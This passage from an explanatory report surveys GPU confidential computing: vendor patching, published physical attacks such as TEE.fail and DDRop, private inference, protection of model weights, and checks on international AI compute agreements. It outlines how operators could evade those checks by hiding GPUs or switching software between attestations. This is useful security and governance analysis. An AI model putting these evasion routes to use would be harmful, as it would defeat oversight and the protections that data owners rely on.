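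| GPUThor | Error correction reduces the risk but does not remove it | NVIDIA recommended error correction in 2025 |

When an update can fix a flaw, the owner has to test the update, restart machines and switch to new attestation values. AMD's (2026) May bulletin on EPYC processors has separate columns for platform firmware, microcode, SEV firmware and the version values that verifiers need. The server maker then has to turn AMD's package into a BIOS update. The server maker MiTAC Computing told customers in June 2025 that fixing one SEV flaw would take new microcode, a BIOS update and a restart, plus new SEV firmware on some machines.

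Owners may also have to wait for a fix. News of Mior was public by November 13, but AMD did not plan to give server makers the platform firmware until December. An owner who depended on that firmware would have had to wait at least 18 days after the news, plus the time the server maker needed. Meanwhile, the owner could either accept the risk or stop using the affected servers for confidential work.

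Owners cannot fix a flaw in the memory encryption hardware by installing an update. Intel told the TEE.fail researchers that microcode cannot change its memory encryption engine. Newer servers do not yet solve the problem either, since the attacks worked on recent processors. Chuang and colleagues say designers still need a way to protect large memories without the weaknesses of today's encryption.

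Owners can instead pay for physical security and give customers evidence of it. Some services now prove that a machine is in a particular cloud company's data centre. Others accept only processors on an approved list, which takes work to maintain because it has to name individual chips. A company with 1,000 servers and two CPUs in each must list 2,000 processors and update the list whenever a technician replaces one.

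When a chip maker calls a flaw out of scope, responsibility for dealing with it shifts to the server's owner and the owner's customers. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, notes that Intel did not assign TEE.fail a CVE, the standard public identifier for a security flaw. A company that tracks risks by CVE number could miss it. Attestation may not reveal the problem either, because an affected machine can still have Intel's best rating. Customers have to decide whether to trust the people who can physically reach the server.

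The makers do not always apply these policies strictly. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes an attack that required physical access and was therefore outside the company's threat model. AMD still released fixes in December 2025 as an extra layer of defence, probably because a firmware change was enough to fix the problem, whereas fixing TEE.fail would require new hardware.

Some software attacks are out of scope too. AMD's *TDXRay* responds to a study that traced the memory accesses of Intel's confidential virtual machines from the host. AMD considers the techniques known side channels outside SEV-SNP's guarantees. This leaves the developers of the customer's software to prevent secrets from affecting which memory addresses a program uses.

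### Why accelerators have fewer published breaks

Gu and colleagues cite eight studies of flaws in SEV-SNP and four in TDX. They also cite four recent attacks on NVIDIA GPUs, but those typically require the attacker and the victim to have direct access to the same GPU. Better design explains part of this difference, but limited scrutiny probably explains more.

The evidence for better design is strongest for physical attacks. TEE.fail and DDRop both require access to the wires to a server's memory modules, whereas an H100's memory is inside the sealed package. The H100's encrypted PCIe link also rejects old data, so an attack like DDRop should fail there. But NVLink traffic in Protected PCIe mode has neither defence, and the encrypted PCIe link still exposes some metadata.

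There is also good evidence that fewer researchers have looked for flaws in the mode. Gu and colleagues cite six recent papers about making it faster and describe a significant gap in knowledge of how it works. *Abstraction of Trusted Execution Environments as the Missing Layer* (2025), a survey of TEEs, left out GPUs partly on the grounds that GPU TEEs were in early research or limited to specialised uses. Most of the GPUs in the 2026 attacks were workstation cards, which are easier for a university to obtain than an eight-GPU server.

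Access is a particular problem because researchers need control of the host to simulate a malicious one, and renting a confidential GPU gives them only the customer's access. Even rentals were hard to get for a long time. *Confidential LLM Inference* reported in September 2025 that only Azure and Google Cloud offered confidential H100s in production and that no cloud company offered the newer B100s in confidential mode. CPU researchers have similar trouble (the Mior team, for example, did not test Zen 3 and Zen 4 chips), but a single CPU server is easier to buy.

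Researchers also have less reason to attack the GPU while the CPU offers an easier way in. TEE.fail defeated NVIDIA's attestation for two applications without finding any flaw in a GPU.

Closed documentation slows research, as the gaps in Gu and colleagues' study show, but it does not stop determined people. AMD's Infinity Fabric is proprietary, yet researchers have broken SEV-SNP through it more than once. *FACEB13D exploit* (Krohn, 2026) describes removing factory limits from an older NVIDIA cryptocurrency-mining card, which restored its full computing speed and all 64 GB of its usable memory. That work did not involve confidential mode, but it shows that outsiders can get past restrictions NVIDIA built into a product.

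A shorter time on the market is the weakest explanation. SEV-SNP dates from 2021, and a timeline by Unmitigated Risk lists the first software attack on its integrity in 2023. NVIDIA's mode has been generally available for nearly three years, since February 2024. Researchers have broken TDX several times, though it is about as old as NVIDIA's mode. They did have a head start with TDX, because it relies on the older SGX for attestation, while NVIDIA's mode has no such predecessor.

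A lack of published flaws is weakest as evidence of security for the firmware on NVIDIA's control processors. *FAARM* (2025), a paper on protecting the firmware of Arm's Mali GPUs, cites an attack called Mole that broke a GPU TEE through a small processor embedded in the GPU. Mole did not involve NVIDIA's products, but NVIDIA's mode also relies on embedded processors, and their firmware is closed.

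## What can AI developers and inspectors rely on it for?

AI companies already use accelerator TEEs to hide users' prompts from the people who run the servers. Protecting a model's weights is harder, because a single theft exposes the whole model permanently. Letting an outside inspector confirm what a data centre runs is harder still, because the inspector has to assume that the machines' owner may be cheating.

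### Keeping prompts from the operator

A prompt stays private only if all the software that reads it runs inside protected hardware. Gloria Z gives the example of a user who runs an AI agent in a TEE on AWS and uses attestation to confirm that it is the right software. The agent sends its prompts to Anthropic's Claude, which runs outside that TEE, so Anthropic can still read them. To hide the prompts from Anthropic too, the TEE would have to include the GPUs that run the model.

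The operator might also try to send one user's requests to a compromised machine. Relays that hide who is asking make this harder.

Apple and Meta already offer such services to consumers using NVIDIA GPUs, and Phala and Tinfoil sell confidential inference. Larger developers of business AI followed in late 2026. The Canadian company Cohere added confidential computing to Model Vault, its service for customers who want dedicated servers. Kerner (2026) reports in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* that Cohere plans to publish all the serving software so that auditors can check that it doesn't log or leak data, which attestation alone cannot show.

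OpenAI began testing Private Inference with a small group of customers on November 25, according to *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026). It had not yet published a price, according to a Chinese news report (凤凰网, *OpenAI测试“私密推理*, 2026). In Japan, Sakura Internet and Acompany ran a model on H200 GPUs while hiding the work from the data centre's operator, but this was a trial (クラウド Watch, *さくらインターネットとAcompany、ソブリンAIの実現に向け国内データセンターのGPU環境を利用したAI処理の検証に成功*, 2026).

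Private inference could hide misuse. Gloria Z proposes putting safety filters inside the attested program, so that every request passes through them and a second private system handles the suspicious ones. An auditor could then confirm, without reading anyone's conversations, that the filters are running. OpenAI has a related feature that lets its staff complete safety reviews without seeing the content. But staff who cannot read conversations will probably find it harder to notice what the filters miss.

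According to 凤凰网, Anthropic lets business customers keep their data in their own cloud accounts under their own keys, and its automated monitoring sends warnings directly to them. This protects stored conversations but does not by itself hide a prompt from the server that processes it.

For customers with sensitive data, private inference is already worth the slowdown. With well-tuned software, a Blackwell server loses only about 1% to 3% of its speed, and the most likely attackers are intruders and curious administrators, who usually can't physically open the server. The case is weaker for a provider whose servers run standard software and lose a third of their speed.

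### Keeping weights from thieves

A breached server exposes the prompts that pass through it, but it can expose all of a model's weights. Every server that runs the model has to keep them secret. Suppose a company has 1,000 servers and each has a 0.1% chance of a successful break-in during a year. If the break-ins are independent, the chance of at least one is:

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

A developer may want the TEE to protect the weights from its own administrators as well as the cloud company's. Users might also try to work out the weights from the model's answers. The hardware cannot prevent this, so the developer has to limit what the serving software reveals.

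界面新闻's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026) reports that NVIDIA launched a confidential bare-metal option on October 21 to help developers of frontier models protect their models and data on other companies' servers.

Security guidance has been slower to cover accelerators. RAND's guide to AI security links confidential computing to seven of its security controls. The commercial products it lists include CPU technologies from AMD, Intel, IBM and Arm, as well as several cloud services, but no GPU or other accelerator. A developer who bought only the CPU protection would leave the weights exposed in the GPU's memory.

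Gloria Z summarises more specific advice from AI companies' own designs. Besides tying the decryption key to attestation, the model's owner should strip the operating system down to what the model needs, leaving out the command line and remote login. Developers should also fix the exact version of every software component, so that nobody can slip in an altered one.

Limiting how fast data can leave the server also makes a model harder to steal. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) note in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that chatbots often send each token with about 200 bytes of formatting. A server that generates 2,500 tokens per second would then send about 0.5 MB per second. If separate network equipment capped the server at 1 MB per second, a thief would need about 4.6 days to copy a 397 GB model, even with nobody else using the connection, which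 would give the owner time to notice.

A TEE is probably worth its cost as one of several protections for a valuable model on rented servers. It makes theft harder for the cloud company's staff and intruders who control the host. The developer still has to trust the data centre's physical security, because cheap physical attacks have defeated the CPU protection the GPU depends on.

### Showing an inspector what a data centre runs

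Governments might one day agree to limit the training of powerful AI models, and each would want to check that the others were complying. Gloria Z imagines a company declaring that its 10,000 GPUs run only approved models. The company gives an inspector a log of its jobs, with hashes in place of confidential data. The inspector has to confirm that the log is accurate, that the jobs follow the rules and that no jobs are missing.

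Attestation can help with accuracy and compliance. The approved program can write the log and enforce the rules, and the inspector can check the program's measurements much as a user's phone would. But the attestation report covers only one confidential virtual machine. The hypervisor could start another one with a forbidden model, and neither could see the other. Petrie and Aarne (2025) likewise argue in *Part II*, a report on hardware for AI agreements, that a TEE makes records harder to falsify but does not stop a developer from running other software.

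Even a small gap in the log could hide a lot of training. Gloria Z uses the stricter limit from a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, which is 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Suppose each GPU performs 10¹⁵ operations per second and the company hides 1% of them:

10,000 × 1% = 100 GPUs

100 × 10¹⁵ = 10¹⁷ operations per second

10²⁴ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10⁷ seconds ≈ 116 days

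Gloria Z rounds this to about 100 days and calls it a rough estimate. Hiding more GPUs shortens the time:

| Share hidden | GPUs | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 1,157 days |
| 1% | 100 | 116 days |
| 5% | 500 | 23 days |
| 10% | 1,000 | 12 days |

These times assume that the GPUs run at full speed. At 40% of full speed, the 100 hidden GPUs would need 289 days.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says a data centre would have to show that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation. A chip-hour is one chip running for an hour. If a violation takes about 278,000 chip-hours and the data centre provides 87.6 million a year, the inspector would have to account for about 99.7% of the year's chip-hours to rule out a single violation.

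An inspector could ask every GPU for attestation, but would need a complete list of the chips. The inspector would also have to repeat the checks often, because an attestation report describes a machine at one moment and the operator could load different software afterwards. Using every GPU for forbidden work for 14 minutes a day would provide about as much computing time as hiding 1% of them, although the constant restarts would waste some of it.

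Measuring electricity could reveal work that the log leaves out. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded 23.4 hours of current flowing to a GPU and trained a detector only on permitted work (inference and idling). The detector caught all 188 attempts to hide training by alternating it with inference, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if that rate held, 10,000 GPUs would produce about 1,100 false alarms an hour. The method detects training, so it might miss a forbidden model that only answers prompts.

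None of these checks covers GPUs in a building the inspector doesn't know about. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements and concludes that, as the amount of computing needed for a violation falls, finding hidden chips would be the first task to become unworkable. According to the paper, satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s. At the same ratio, 100 GPUs would use 0.1 megawatts.

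### When a state owns the machines

A cloud company that attacks its customers' TEEs risks lawsuits and lost business, but a state that wants to break an agreement can practise attacks on its own machines in secret. It may also be able to force a chip maker to hand over the keys that the maker's attestation reports depend on.

Cankaya, who works at MIRI, assumes in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that the inspector's government wants to steal the inspected side's weights, code and training data. Both sides therefore need to trust the equipment. Cankaya doubts that rival states would trust commercial chip makers to resist foreign governments, or even their own.

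Researchers disagree about how close today's TEEs are to meeting this standard. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* lists both hardware mechanisms for AI security and the verification of computing workloads as unsolved problems. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates the readiness of 20 mechanisms. Ansari says accelerator TEEs still need research before governments can rely on them to verify workloads, but expects ordinary remote attestation to be ready sooner.

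Part of Ansari's reasoning is out of date. The paper says confidential computing does not yet support several GPUs working together, but NVIDIA's newer systems allow this. The rating is still reasonable, because a large training run can use thousands of GPUs across many racks, and no published test shows one TEE covering them all.

Ansari also argues that protection against states does not have to be perfect, as long as tampering leaves evidence that inspectors can find. Nuclear inspectors use a similar standard. A state could open and alter a few chips in a laboratory, but doing this to thousands would be impractical. Cankaya adds that a state trying to cheat secretly fails if inspectors catch it even once.

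This argument is weaker when a small number of machines is enough. The 100 hidden GPUs in the example would fit in 13 servers. If each server needed one device like the DDRop team's, with $159 of parts, the parts would cost about $2,100. Inspectors would have to open servers at random or watch them constantly to find such devices.

Gloria Z is more optimistic because companies have commercial reasons to solve many of the same problems. A business that sells private inference already has to publish its software, keep its measurements current and let customers check its machines. Inspectors could build on that work, so governments would not have to persuade companies to install a separate system.

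Commercial demand will probably improve the software and make attestation easier to check. But it gives companies much less reason to defend against states, as Gloria Z acknowledges, and customers have little need to know what the rest of a data centre is doing. Gloria Z considers trust in the chip makers' keys the biggest open question and hopes that open designs such as OpenTitan and Caliptra will make the hardware easier to inspect.

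### Checks that do not rely on the chip maker

Petrie and Aarne propose adding a small "guarantee processor" to each accelerator. It would monitor the accelerator's work, check it against agreed rules and sign a certificate without revealing the model or data. A secure enclosure would either show evidence of tampering or disable the accelerator if someone opened the enclosure. In the strongest version, all data entering or leaving the accelerator would pass through the guarantee processor, so inspectors wouldn't have to trust the accelerator.

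A guarantee processor can be much simpler than a GPU, and its maker can publish the design without revealing the GPU's secrets. But chips take a long time to develop and replace. Petrie and Aarne estimate that accelerators with built-in guarantee processors would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier AI development. Replacing the network cards in existing servers could be faster.

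Cankaya would rather avoid any chip that both sides have to trust. Researchers in nuclear arms control have spent three decades trying to build such electronics, and according to Cankaya they have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. The alternative is to watch the data centre's network connections:

1. Devices called network taps compute hashes of all the data entering and leaving the data centre, and send only the hashes to the inspector.
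2. A glass fibre splitter gives the owner a copy of everything the taps send. The owner recomputes the hashes to make sure that no secrets are leaking.
3. The inspector later chooses some hashes at random, and the owner loads the matching data into an isolated set of computers at the data centre.
4. Computers trusted by each side repeat the work separately. They release a result only if they agree.

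The inspector doesn't have to check every record. If a fraction *p* of the records is false and the inspector checks *k* of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of records were false, 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one. If 1% were false, 320 checks would give the same chance.

Network taps don't stop a hidden training run, but they make it harder to send the finished model out over the network. Guards would still have to keep anyone from carrying it out on a drive. Repeating the work is also difficult, because AI models can give slightly different results each time they run. Cankaya and colleagues have published a design for the device at the network boundary, and expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a few engineers for several months.

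Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, recommend combining several methods. Security features inside the chips could eventually give the most precise evidence, while taps and power sensors could be added to existing equipment. Interviews, whistleblower programmes and intelligence work need no new hardware. The researchers expect states to be able to get around the technical methods until much more research and testing is done.

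Domestic regulators could use TEEs sooner. Petrie and Aarne think TEE records may be secure enough for rules within one country, where a company would struggle to hide a major effort to attack the hardware. A regulator with legal powers could also question employees and inspect the building, so it would not have to rely on attestation alone.
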